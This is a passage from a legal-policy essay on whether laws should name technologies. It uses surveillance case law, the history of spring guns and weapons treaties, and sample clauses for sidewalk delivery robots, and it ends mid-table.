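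- **Pretense.** Neutral law may protect established businesses against new ones. Linford accepts this but calls it a deliberate policy choice, which Congress was entitled to make.

Greenberg diagnoses the problem better, and Linford mostly agrees with that diagnosis. Even Dickinson and Frazier admit that supposedly neutral laws may contain assumptions about the technology of their day. Linford is more convincing on the remedy, since naming technologies does not make their effects easier to foresee. The problem of perspective seems the most serious for autonomous systems. A lawyer can describe a robotaxi's illegal turn as an act of driving or as the result of a design decision made months earlier, and the two descriptions lead to different defendants.

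One advantage of specific laws, as Paul Ohm argued in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), is that legislators have to revisit them once the technology they name falls out of use. A neutral law continues to apply as technology changes, so nobody has to ask whether it still strikes the right balance.

But legislators can revisit an issue and still decide nothing. Linford notes that Congress considered legalizing home video recording in the early 1980s and then waited for the Supreme Court to rule. Section 702, an American surveillance law, has an expiry date, yet Congress failed to agree on its renewal in April 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal*. Dickinson and Frazier add that outdated statutes tend to survive because businesses have adapted to them. Ohm's argument is strongest where something concrete happens if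 legislators do nothing.

Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, go further, arguing that neutral law sometimes requires specific law. They add compensation to equal treatment and durability as goals of neutral law, meaning that the law should intervene when a particular design threatens the substance of a human right. Suppose a general right to private reading was secure when nobody could record every page a person opened. If tracking software makes such records routine and the wording of the right stays the same, readers lose protection, and a rule about the software could restore it.

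A specific rule of this kind may itself discriminate against a design, so compensation can conflict with equal treatment. Dickinson and Frazier concede that the scale, speed and opacity of AI challenge existing doctrines, and they accept narrow, temporary statutes where a new risk is truly systemic. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* rejects both the EU's comprehensive AI Act and a proposed American moratorium on state AI laws. It recommends a few safeguards based on existing law, such as documentation duties. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must show that people have lost protection, and how.

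### How cheap tracking changed an old permission

American police have long been free to follow a person through public streets without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but watching someone in public did not count as one. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to officers who used a beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in a container of chloroform, to track the container to a suspect's cabin. The justices added that round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen might call for different principles.

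*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) examines what happened to that permission as tracking became cheap. It starts from Harry Surden's 2007 argument that physical and technical obstacles can protect people much as legal rights do, because they make an intrusion expensive. Surden called these protections structural rights. A new technology can remove one suddenly, without any change in the law, and he advised policymakers to replace the lost practical obstacle with a legal one.

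Antoine Jones lost a protection of this kind in 2005. Federal agents who suspected him of dealing drugs attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep he often drove. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, they had a warrant to install it in Washington, DC, but installed it in Maryland. The agents tracked the car for 28 days, and Jones received a life sentence.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agents had carried out a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on the physical intrusion on Jones's property. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* points out that his test gives little guidance where police do not need to install anything. Scalia left open whether electronic tracking without a trespass would also be unconstitutional, in a passage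 reproduced in Blackman's *Instant Analysis* (2012).

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, came closer to Surden. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices supported that view.

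Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani worked them out. They assumed that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, added vehicle costs and service fees, and left out the price of equipment.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Five agents following covertly on foot | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
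| One car following a beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company data (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone company data (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone company data (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over four weeks, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device. The beeper saved much less than GPS because two agents still had to follow it by car. With GPS, agents spend four hours in total installing and removing the device, and nobody has to be on duty in between. Soltani (2014) warns in *The Cost of Surveillance* that once the cost approaches zero, outdated laws are the only limit left.

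Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb: a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. This would explain why the justices treated the beeper and the GPS device differently. The beeper cut the hourly cost of following a car by somewhat more than half. GPS cut the beeper's hourly cost by a factor of eleven for a single day of tracking and nearly three hundred for four weeks.

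Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. It also has a loophole, because they compare each technique with the previous generation. Two successive eightfold cuts in cost would make tracking 64 times cheaper without triggering the rule. Their figures also exclude the cost of reviewing the data. When an agent had to read the logs, that cost limited how many people the police could usefully track. Software that picks out suspicious journeys on its own removes much of that limit.

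A broader objection comes from *Knotts*, where the Court refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional in itself. Bankston and Soltani answer that efficiency is desirable, but they object to a radical increase in police power without new legal limits.

The Court has since moved further in Surden's direction. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone company's records of the cell sites a phone has used. Such records cover everyone with a phone and let police trace the past movements of someone nobody suspected at the time. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the majority applied the same reasoning to Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes to within 20 meters. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which covers data on all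 phones near a place around a given time.

The government argued that two hours of data were too few to count as a search, but the majority refused to make the answer depend on the amount of data. It also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they hand to a company. According to the Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr had defended that doctrine as technologically neutral because it stops criminals from using technology to escape the old balance between security and privacy. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that if people could reasonably expect to keep something from the government before, a new invention should not change that. Both sides could claim to be keeping an old balance, so appealing to balance did not settle which rule to extend.

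Defenders of general law can fairly point out that courts could apply the Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, to smartphones, but the delay in doing so is harder to defend. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Court ruled in June 2026, Google had moved the location data onto users' devices. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because evidence that police gather in good faith under a warrant can still be used.

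Waiting may also weaken the protection. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law bases its limits on what people expect, while people gradually get used to surveillance. If courts rule ten years late, fewer people may expect privacy by then.

The old permission let police follow people freely because following them was hard. In Bennett Moses's classification, its main fault is that this premise no longer holds. Lawyers argued over the meaning of "search", which made the problem look like uncertainty, but no definition could make tracking hard again. The brake standard's fault is that it covers too much, which an exception would fix. If a machine causes harm that no existing rule covers, the remedy is a special new law.

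### A test: what the person used to do

A GPS tracker makes no choices and is not an autonomous system, but it took over work from human agents, and several restraints disappeared with them. The following test combines Surden's point about practical limits with the arguments over neutrality. None of the authors discussed here proposes it in this form.

The drafter lists what the human operator did under the old rule, including tasks the text leaves out because any person would have done them. Five tasks cover most cases. The operator identified the target, hesitated before acting, could refuse an improper order, limited the speed and number of actions, and answered for any harm. The drafter then asks who performs each task now. The table applies this method to the police surveillance in *Jones*.

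| Task | Agents in five cars | GPS device |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Agents can see who is driving | The device tracks the car, whoever drives it |
| Hesitate | A supervisor must decide whether the case is worth a team of agents | At $240 a month, there is little reason to pause |
| Refuse | Any of the agents can object | Only the few people who order or install the device can object |
| Limit speed and number | The number of agents limits the number of suspects | Adding a suspect costs little |
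| Answer for harm | Agents can testify about what they did and saw | The officers who ordered the tracking can testify, but nobody watched |

A warrant requirement gives a judge two of these tasks, because the judge can hesitate or refuse. The test also helps identify what a particular warrant leaves out. In *Chatrie*, a magistrate approved a process in which the police would narrow a list of phones while Google supplied more data about those that remained. No judge supervised the later steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the search unlawful because this left too much discretion to Google and the police.

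Sometimes the machine performs the task itself, and does it better than a person would. Software may read a number plate more reliably than a tired agent, and it will not follow someone out of spite. People hesitate out of prejudice or laziness as well as conscience, so some human restraints are not worth preserving. When nobody performs a task any more, that is a flaw only if the rule was acceptable because somebody did. The drafter can test this by asking whether the original lawmakers would have written the same rule if they had known that nobody would perform the task. For example, lawmakers who let a constable follow a suspect on foot would probably have added conditions if one constable could have followed everyone in a city.

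The last task, answering for harm, can seem secure when it is not, because an insured company may pay the victim while nobody can explain what went wrong. Herbosch traces this to machine learning, in which programmers do not write the decision procedure and often cannot predict or explain a particular output. Payment may be enough if the old rule only allocated losses, but not if it required the operator to justify a decision to the person affected.

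### Prohibitions and permissions

Whether that coverage is a flaw depends heavily on whether the rule forbids or permits something. When a prohibition extends to autonomous systems without mentioning them, people get protection from a new source of harm, and the main risk is that the rule also stops something useful. When a permission extends in the same way, somebody gains a power that no legislature considered. Chopra's remark that there is no AI exemption is reassuring when applied to laws against fraud, but it would be much less reassuring if applied to a statute that lets an officer search a house.

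Abbott's argument for equal treatment is weaker here too. Holding a machine's owner to the same standard as everyone else keeps competition between people and machines fair. But people and machines don't compete on equal terms for an official's power to search or fine. Lawmakers gave that power to particular people, often after they had been trained and had sworn an oath.

Overbroad prohibitions also tend to come to light sooner than overbroad permissions. They often hurt a company or an enthusiast who knows about the rule and has a reason to complain. Pirker went to court, and Google wrote to its regulator. An overbroad permission may hurt people who never find out, such as the targets of secret tracking, which works only while they are unaware of it. Crootof and Ard similarly argue that under a permissive approach to new technology, the people it harms have to campaign for a rule, while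 under a precautionary approach, the people who profit have to do the campaigning, and small, well-organized groups campaign more effectively.

A drafter can therefore usually tolerate an accidental prohibition for longer than an accidental permission. The main exception is a prohibition that blocks a safer machine, because the people the machine would have saved do not know who they are and cannot complain either.

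A rule's grammar doesn't reliably show which kind it is. The police didn't need a statute to let them follow Jones around Washington, because they were free to do whatever no rule forbade. The drafter should identify who gains freedom to act and who is affected when they use it.

### When decisions multiply

The effect of removing a limit on the number of decisions is easy to underestimate, because each decision may look just like the ones people used to make. Imagine a city with 500,000 cars, where the law permits an officer to fine any car that appears to be parked illegally. Wardens check 1,000 cars a day and wrongly fine one of them. The city tolerates this because a clerk can hear ten appeals a day and cancel the mistakes. The city then installs cameras with software that issues fines automatically. The software is as accurate as the wardens, but it makes a million checks a day, so it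 issues about 1,000 wrong fines a day, far more than the clerk can review.

The number of wrongful fines is the number of checks multiplied by the error rate:

- Wardens: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 wrongful fine a day
- Software: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 wrongful fines a day

The wardens wrongly fined about one car in 1,400 a year, while the software wrongly fines the average car once every 16 months. If every owner appeals, the clerk can hear only one case in a hundred.

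Greater accuracy may not offset the larger number of decisions. If the number of decisions rises by a factor *k* and the error rate falls by a factor *a*, the number of errors changes by a factor of *k/a*. Software ten times as accurate as the wardens would still issue 100 wrongful fines a day. To get back to one a day, it would have to make only one mistake in a million checks. Its errors may also cluster. A warden might misread a faded sign once, but software that misreads it could fine every car on the street until somebody corrects the fault.

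The benefits may grow as well if the cameras keep far more fire lanes clear. Whether the city should care about the rate of error or the number of errors depends on why it tolerated mistakes. In medical screening, a steady error rate may be good enough because each check may help the person screened. In the parking example, the number of errors matters because the city relied on the clerk, who can still hear only ten appeals a day.

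Judges sometimes have good reason to ignore the total. In a Canadian case about online music previews, which Craig discusses, the Supreme Court refused to consider the total number of samples a service had streamed, because doing so would have put digital services at a disadvantage. That approach suits short music previews, but a court that judged the parking cameras one fine at a time would miss the change altogether.

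## What happened with rules on traps, mines and submarines

Long before robotaxis, landowners and navies set weapons that could fire with nobody present, and lawmakers tried several kinds of wording to control them. This history is a better test of rules about absent operators than of rules about machines that choose. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) defines an autonomous weapon system partly by its ability to act on "conclusions derived from gathered information", which a shotgun wired to a door cannot do. Submarines had crews, but they did not fit the assumptions behind rules that lawyers had written for surface ships.

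### Spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm that goes off when somebody touches a wire or opens a door. English landowners hid them in woods and gardens to deter trespassers and thieves. The later Connecticut case *Johnson v. Patterson* recounts *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), in which a man gathering nuts stepped on a wire in a wood that held nine or ten spring guns. The judges had no rule about spring guns, so they relied on the general principle that someone who knowingly runs a risk cannot sue over it. They refused him damages because he knew about the guns. In effect, landowners could shoot trespassers with spring guns as long as they warned them first.

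After a public outcry, Parliament overrode the decision seven years later. The 1827 Act made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to inflict grievous bodily harm, but exempted guns that protected a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise, according to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974).

The following year, English judges decided *Bird v Holbrook*, which arose from a shooting before the Act. Holbrook had lost flowers and roots worth £20 from his walled garden, so he set a spring gun there with wires across the paths. Bird, unaware of the gun, went in to fetch a stray peafowl and was shot. The lack of a warning would have been enough for him to win, as he did, but Justice Burrough added that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". On that principle the nut gatherer should have won too, since the owner of the wood had no right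 to shoot him in person, with or without a warning.

American courts adopted the principle, most famously in an Iowa case. In 1967 Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. He later sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

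The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). It quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a landowner may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Posting a notice does not give him the right to do so.

The principle mattered less in this case than its fame suggests. American law already valued life above property, so Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot someone himself for stealing bottles. The principle only stopped him from arguing that a gun set five weeks earlier was different. Justice Larson, dissenting, wanted a jury to decide whether the Brineys had meant to shoot anyone or only to frighten them. Intent is harder to determine when the person who set the gun is miles away and has never seen the victim.

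### What the principle leaves out

Several American courts accepted that a device may do whatever its owner could lawfully do, which seems to follow from the rule that it may do no more than that. They excused the owner of a spring gun if the intruder turned out to be someone the owner could lawfully have shot in person.

Don Ceballos relied on that exception in California. After somebody tried to force his garage lock, he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to the door. While Ceballos was out, an unarmed sixteen-year-old boy opened the door and the pistol shot him in the face. Ceballos argued that the law would have allowed him to shoot a burglar in person, so it also allowed him to set up a pistol to do so in his absence.

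The Supreme Court of California refused to apply the exception in criminal cases. An owner who is present may realize that deadly force is unnecessary, but mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". The exception also made guilt depend on luck, because a man who wires a pistol to a door cannot know whether a murderer or a firefighter will open it. In one case cited in *Katko*, a Virginia policeman died when he opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

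A court that compares only the force used will overlook two of the human tasks covered by the test, identifying the target and hesitating. For example, an owner's right to shoot an armed attacker is based on the assumption that the owner can see the attacker is armed. The principle is therefore reliable for setting limits on force but dangerous when used to permit it.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a pattern for state legislatures, avoids the problem by regulating the device itself. Under section 3.06(5), a person may use a device to protect property only on three conditions:

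- It is not designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the user does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
- Its use is reasonable in the circumstances as the user believes them to be.
- People customarily use such a device for this purpose, or the user takes reasonable care to warn probable intruders.

The word "device" does not specify a mechanism, but the drafters wrote the clause specifically for force that a machine applies on a person's behalf. A court can judge the device by its design and by what the user knew when setting it, regardless of who later opens the door. The clause has no exception for houses at night, and a warning cannot excuse a deadly device.

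Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, asks what *Katko* implies for security robots. Section 3.06(5) deals with the question fairly well, although its drafters were probably thinking of spring guns. An armed robot guarding an empty warehouse would fail the first condition, while one that photographed intruders and sounded an alarm would probably pass. This silent extension is worth keeping, but the clause covers the protection of property and does not settle what a machine may do to protect people.

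Tennessee Code's *Use of device to protect property* (2026) follows this wording closely. Iowa's legislators chose a blunter rule after *Katko*. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap anywhere if it is meant for a person and can cause serious injury. The prosecutor does not have to consider what the intruder was doing or what the owner could have done in person.

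These rules could work because they were well worded, easy to obey and easy to enforce. A landowner who gave up a spring gun could still buy a better lock, and a wounded victim knew whose gun it was and could take the owner to court.

### Sea mines

Governments at war have much more to lose by giving up a weapon, and usually no court can stop them from using it. CNAS (2022), a report from an American think tank, draws on studies in which Crootof and Sean Watts compared past attempts at arms control. The six characteristics that Watts says affect whether regulation of a weapon succeeds are effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. All six describe the weapon or its reputation rather than the wording of the rule, so drafters should be slow to credit or blame the wording when a rule on weapons succeeds or fails.

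An automatic contact mine explodes when any ship strikes it, military or civilian. Britain proposed banning such mines at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, partly to protect neutral shipping, but other governments found them too useful. The convention they agreed on instead regulates what happens to mines after people stop controlling them. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it misses its target.

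The drafters started from the absence of an operator and asked what the machine had to do without one, rather than silently extending an existing rule to it. The one-hour limit also gave engineers a requirement they could build into a mine and test.

The convention's other rules were much weaker. It banned laying mines off enemy ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. Navies had to announce dangerous areas only when "military exigencies" allowed. A country without suitable mines had to convert its stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Britain formally reserved the right to contest the legality of acts that the convention did not prohibit.

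According to Dijkhoff (2021), in *War Law and Technology*, navies broke the convention many times in the two world wars. They also laid new types of mine, called influence mines, which respond to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without touching it. The convention did not cover these because its drafters had specified the trigger used at the time, limiting the rules to "contact" mines.

But a definition that included influence mines might not have helped much, because the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* finds that, strictly speaking, the convention has not applied in any war since 1907. But the article concludes that it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice.

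### Landmines

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses a functional definition, one based on what a device does rather than what it is made of. It covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure, incapacitate or kill. A mine is a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. The words "presence" and "proximity" cover mines that explode without being touched, which the earlier rule on "contact" mines at sea did not, so replacing a pressure plate with a heat sensor does not take a mine outside the ban.

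The same explosive can be legal or illegal depending on what sets it off, as the following table shows.

| Weapon | What sets it off | Within the 1997 ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Buried mine with a pressure plate | A person's footstep | Yes |
| Directional mine with a tripwire | A person walking into the wire | Yes |
| The same directional mine with a hand switch | A soldier who decides to fire | No |
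| Anti-vehicle mine | A vehicle | No |
| Mine with a camera and software that recognizes people | A person's presence | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Gun turret with the same camera and software | A person's presence | No, because it fires bullets and is not a mine |

The second and third rows show the definition's strength. It did not have to describe human control, because the treaty bans weapons that the victim sets off. The last row shows the definition's limit, since it is neutral about sensors but specific about munitions. The turret may raise the same concern as the mine, but the treaty's negotiators were dealing with a particular weapon that was maiming civilians.

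A 1996 protocol, which restricted mines without banning them, had defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The 1997 drafters dropped "primarily" so that a government could no longer argue that a mine fell outside the definition because it had some other main purpose.

More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Their reasons were military, and the treaty's definition still fitted the weapon. The treaty's earlier success had also owed much to factors other than the definition, including a public campaign and many members' ability to manage without mines. Two of the factors on Watts's list affected the ban, which was helped by the weapon's notoriety and hurt by its effectiveness.

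*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that the 1996 protocol is the better model because the major military powers would comply more readily with regulation than with a ban. That may be right, but it concerns how much to prohibit, and a drafter could still combine the precise 1997 definition with milder restrictions.

### Submarines

A surface warship could traditionally stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and take it into port. It could sink the ship only in special circumstances, after moving the people on board to safety. German submarines sank more than 5,000 ships in the First World War, many without warning, and Britain tried to have submarines banned.

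When that failed, governments extended the old rules to submarines. A 1922 treaty did so expressly and would have punished violators as if for piracy, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. Article 22 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty repeated the substance without the penalty. A warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", could not sink a merchant ship without first placing its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the ship's own boats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was close enough in the prevailing sea and weather.

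Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan confirmed the article in a protocol of 1936 and invited other countries to join. Germany was the first to accept, according to *Submarine and Place of Safety* (1941). Hoffman writes in *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare* that the protocol bound 48 nations and was consistently violated in the Second World War.

The governments chose to cover submarines explicitly, but they left unchanged a procedure that assumed a large ship with men to spare. To stop a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, where it was most vulnerable and a single shell or collision might sink it. It had no room for the merchant ship's crew and too few sailors to take over the captured ship. Waiting until everyone was safe gave the merchant ship time to call for help by radio.

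Rescuing survivors was dangerous too. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* describes a German submarine crew who found that the ship they had torpedoed was carrying Italian prisoners of war. The crew broadcast an appeal for others to respect the rescue, and an Allied aircraft attacked them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine fleet, then ordered his crews not to attempt rescues.

Submarine crews could rarely follow the rule, much as Google's car could not meet the American brake standard. NHTSA could keep that car off the road, but nobody could keep submarines in port, so the submarine rule did not hold.

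According to a trial document published by Harvard Law School, Dönitz's lawyer argued at Nuremberg that the governments had dropped the penalties of 1922 because they recognized that criminal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare. He also questioned the American admiral Chester Nimitz in writing, hoping to show that the United States had read the protocol as Germany had and that German conduct was therefore legal.

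The tribunal did not accept that the rule had lapsed. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* recounts that it found Dönitz had violated the protocol and sentenced him to ten years in prison for all his offences. But the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025) notes that none of those years was for submarine warfare. The judges took into account a 1940 British order to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Nimitz's answer that American submarines had fought without restriction in the Pacific from the first day.

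They also declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. Britain had given these ships guns and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. The old procedure depended on merchant ships being harmless, and by then many were not.

The wording clearly contributed to the failure, but it is impossible to say how much. Submarines could cut off an island's food and fuel, and no government at war would lightly give up that ability, so a rule designed around submarines' weaknesses might have fared no better, though nobody tried one. Britain and the United States had wanted to abolish submarines, so a rule that made them nearly useless against merchant ships may have suited both governments well enough.

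Jensen takes a more favourable view of old rules in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), arguing that they signalled to governments how to use balloons, submarines and aircraft lawfully. The signal from the 1936 submarine rules was unusually clear, but the main naval powers disregarded it within a few years.

The Lieber Institute describes a similar difficulty today. Every commander must distinguish warships from civilian vessels. The British submarine that sank the *General Belgrano* in 1982 raised its periscope at least five times while tracking the cruiser, then fired from about a nautical mile away. Raising a periscope near a modern fleet invites immediate attack, so commanders may have to identify a target by sound. Under American military guidance, submarines must obey the same rules as surface ships, but a rule may apply differently to them.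 This gives commanders very little guidance on how certain they should be of a target's identity before firing.

### Bullets and balloons

In 1868 sixteen states met in St. Petersburg to discuss a new Russian bullet that exploded on impact. Prussia wanted to cover military uses of science in general, but Britain and France insisted on a narrower scope. The resulting declaration banned projectiles under 400 grams that were explosive or carried fulminating or inflammable substances. The weight limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, which no army would give up.

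The ban soon proved both too narrow and too broad. It did not cover expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and cause terrible wounds but do not explode. It did cover the small explosive and incendiary rounds that airmen later fired at airships and aircraft, where the main target was a machine. Dijkhoff judges the ban too specific to last and thinks the declaration's real influence came from its preamble, which condemned weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men. That idea became a binding rule in 1899.

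The bullet ban had other weaknesses. Russia had proposed it partly because the bullets endangered its own soldiers, so it lost little by giving them up. Dijkhoff also observes that governments at war read restrictions on themselves as narrowly as they can, which would have been a problem for any wording.

At The Hague in 1899, delegates argued over whether to repeat the approach for expanding bullets. Captain Crozier of the United States proposed banning all bullets that inflict needlessly cruel wounds. He warned that inventors would design around a specific ban, and that such a ban might also outlaw some future expanding bullet that was not cruel. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael replied that nobody could say what "needlessly cruel" meant, and that without a specified limit the rule would achieve nothing. The specific text won, partly because the chairman put it to the vote before the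 broader American amendment.

The bullet ban is still in force. A narrow rule can last if the thing it names stays recognizable and armies do not badly need it. It is also easier to prove that a soldier used a banned bullet than that a wound was needlessly cruel. Crozier was right that the rule did not cover other cruel bullets, but the general ban on unnecessary suffering does, at least in principle.

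The same conference imposed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. The ban also covered "methods of a similar nature", which the delegates understood to include inventions still to come, so aeroplanes did not make it obsolete. Instead, governments became less willing to be bound. In 1899 bombing from the air hardly worked, and the minutes of the debate fill a single page. By 1907 the rule had expired and flight looked promising. Fewer states supported a renewal, and Russia now opposed it. The states that agreed extended the rule until a third peace conference, which never met, so technically it remains in force. Italy was bombing from the air by 1911 or 1912.

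Paul Ohm argued for specific laws on the grounds that they make legislators revisit the question. The balloon declaration did make governments revisit it, but they were less willing to restrict themselves than before.

In 1907 the drafters also tried neutral wording. They added "by whatever means" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns so that it would cover attacks from the air. They reasoned that a bomb from an aircraft is no crueller than a shell from a ship. Dijkhoff objects that aircraft could make such attacks cheaper and easier, and so multiply the suffering even if no single attack was worse. The word "undefended" also made more sense for a town that an army could enter unopposed than for a city far behind the front.

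The technology-neutral article did little to restrain bombing in either world war. But a 1923 draft with 62 articles specifically for air warfare never took effect. By then governments had seen what bombers could do, and many did not want to give them up.

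## Choosing the wording and keeping it current

Broader wording in the 1907 convention might not have stopped navies from laying magnetic mines, but the wording was what its drafters could control. Drafters today can choose from about six techniques, and most statutes combine several.

### Six drafting devices

Suppose a city wants rules for machines that carry goods along its sidewalks. It could start with a functional definition:

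> "Delivery machine" means a machine that carries goods along a sidewalk and chooses its own movements.

A definition based on carrying goods and choosing its own movements covers a machine with wheels or legs, and it will still apply whatever technology steers the machine in ten years. When functional definitions fail, it is usually because they cover too much. This one would also cover a self-steering wheelchair with a shopping bag on the back.

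The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI mainly by its use. AI that serves as a "safety component" of certain products counts as high-risk and is subject to many duties. Lawmakers concluded that the original definition could cover too much, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed it. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the company that provides the system determines that purpose. Because a company could describe a dangerous system as a convenience, the amended Act also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, elevator software whose failure could open the doors onto an empty shaft is a safety component even if the company calls it a convenience, while software that only sends the nearest elevator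 to a waiting passenger is not.

A performance standard for the same machines might read:

> A delivery machine must stop within 50 centimetres when a person steps in front of it.

An inspector can check this with a tape measure. When such a test fails, it is usually because it captures only part of the aim and engineers design for the test. A machine that always stops in time may still park across a wheelchair ramp. A test can also hide an assumption about design, as the American test of stopping distance assumes a brake pedal.

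The city could also use a deeming clause:

> While a delivery machine is moving, the company that holds its permit counts as its driver.

One such sentence can adapt a whole traffic code, but it may carry over too much or too little. It might, for example, require an eye test, which a company cannot take. The 2022 amendment to the Vienna Convention carried over too little, because it left the driver's other duties unassigned. A careful drafter lists the duties that pass to the company. The AI Act gained a deeming clause in 2026, under which a high-risk system counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Companies no longer have to prove the same thing twice, but the protection now depends on the quality of the checks under the other law.

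Drafters can also include or exclude autonomous systems expressly:

> This section applies whether or not a person is controlling the machine.

When a rule expressly includes or excludes a machine, someone has considered whether to cover it. An inclusion fails if the machine cannot do what the rule demands, as happened when the 1930 naval treaty named submarines. An exclusion can fail because a court may infer that the rule covers everything not excluded. The EU wrote a narrow exclusion into its 2026 ban on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Brightening a photograph is manipulation in the ordinary sense, so lawmakers added that a change counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity shown.

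A numerical threshold gives the most certainty:

> This Part applies to any company that operates more than 100 delivery machines in the city.

A threshold of 100 machines is easy to understand, but a company can arrange to stay below it. The owner of 250 machines could divide them among three subsidiaries, so the clause should add together the machines of companies under common ownership. The threshold will also become outdated, because a fleet of 100 machines may be large this year but ordinary for a grocer in ten years.

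Finally, a statute can state a general duty and leave the detail to lower rules:

> An operator shall take reasonable care that its machines do not injure anyone. The transport agency shall set tests for speed and stopping.

The agency can then change a test without asking lawmakers to amend the statute. But if the detail is late, operators have a duty before anyone has settled what it requires in practice. The technical standards for the AI Act were so late that the EU postponed the duties.

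### One duty in three versions

Suppose two new machines are about to appear on the city's sidewalks. One is a six-wheeled robot that belongs to a delivery company and steers itself with cameras and a laser sensor. The other is a two-legged household robot whose owner sends it out for groceries. A software company supplies the household robot's control program and updates it every month.

A neutral version of the duty to protect pedestrians would not mention machines at all:

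> Anyone who sends goods along a sidewalk shall take reasonable care to avoid injuring pedestrians.

A specific version would describe the robot that the drafter has already seen:

> The operator of a wheeled delivery robot shall fit it with a laser sensor and keep its speed below 6 kilometres an hour.

A mixed version could use the functional definition of a delivery machine and add a clear addressee:

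> (1) A person may use a delivery machine on a sidewalk only if a company has registered as responsible for it.
>
> (2) The company must take reasonable care that the machine does not injure anyone.
>
> (3) The transport agency must set a speed limit and a stopping test for each type of machine. Until it does, a machine of that type must stay below 3 kilometres an hour.

| Version | Company's wheeled robot | Household's legged robot |
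|---|---|---|
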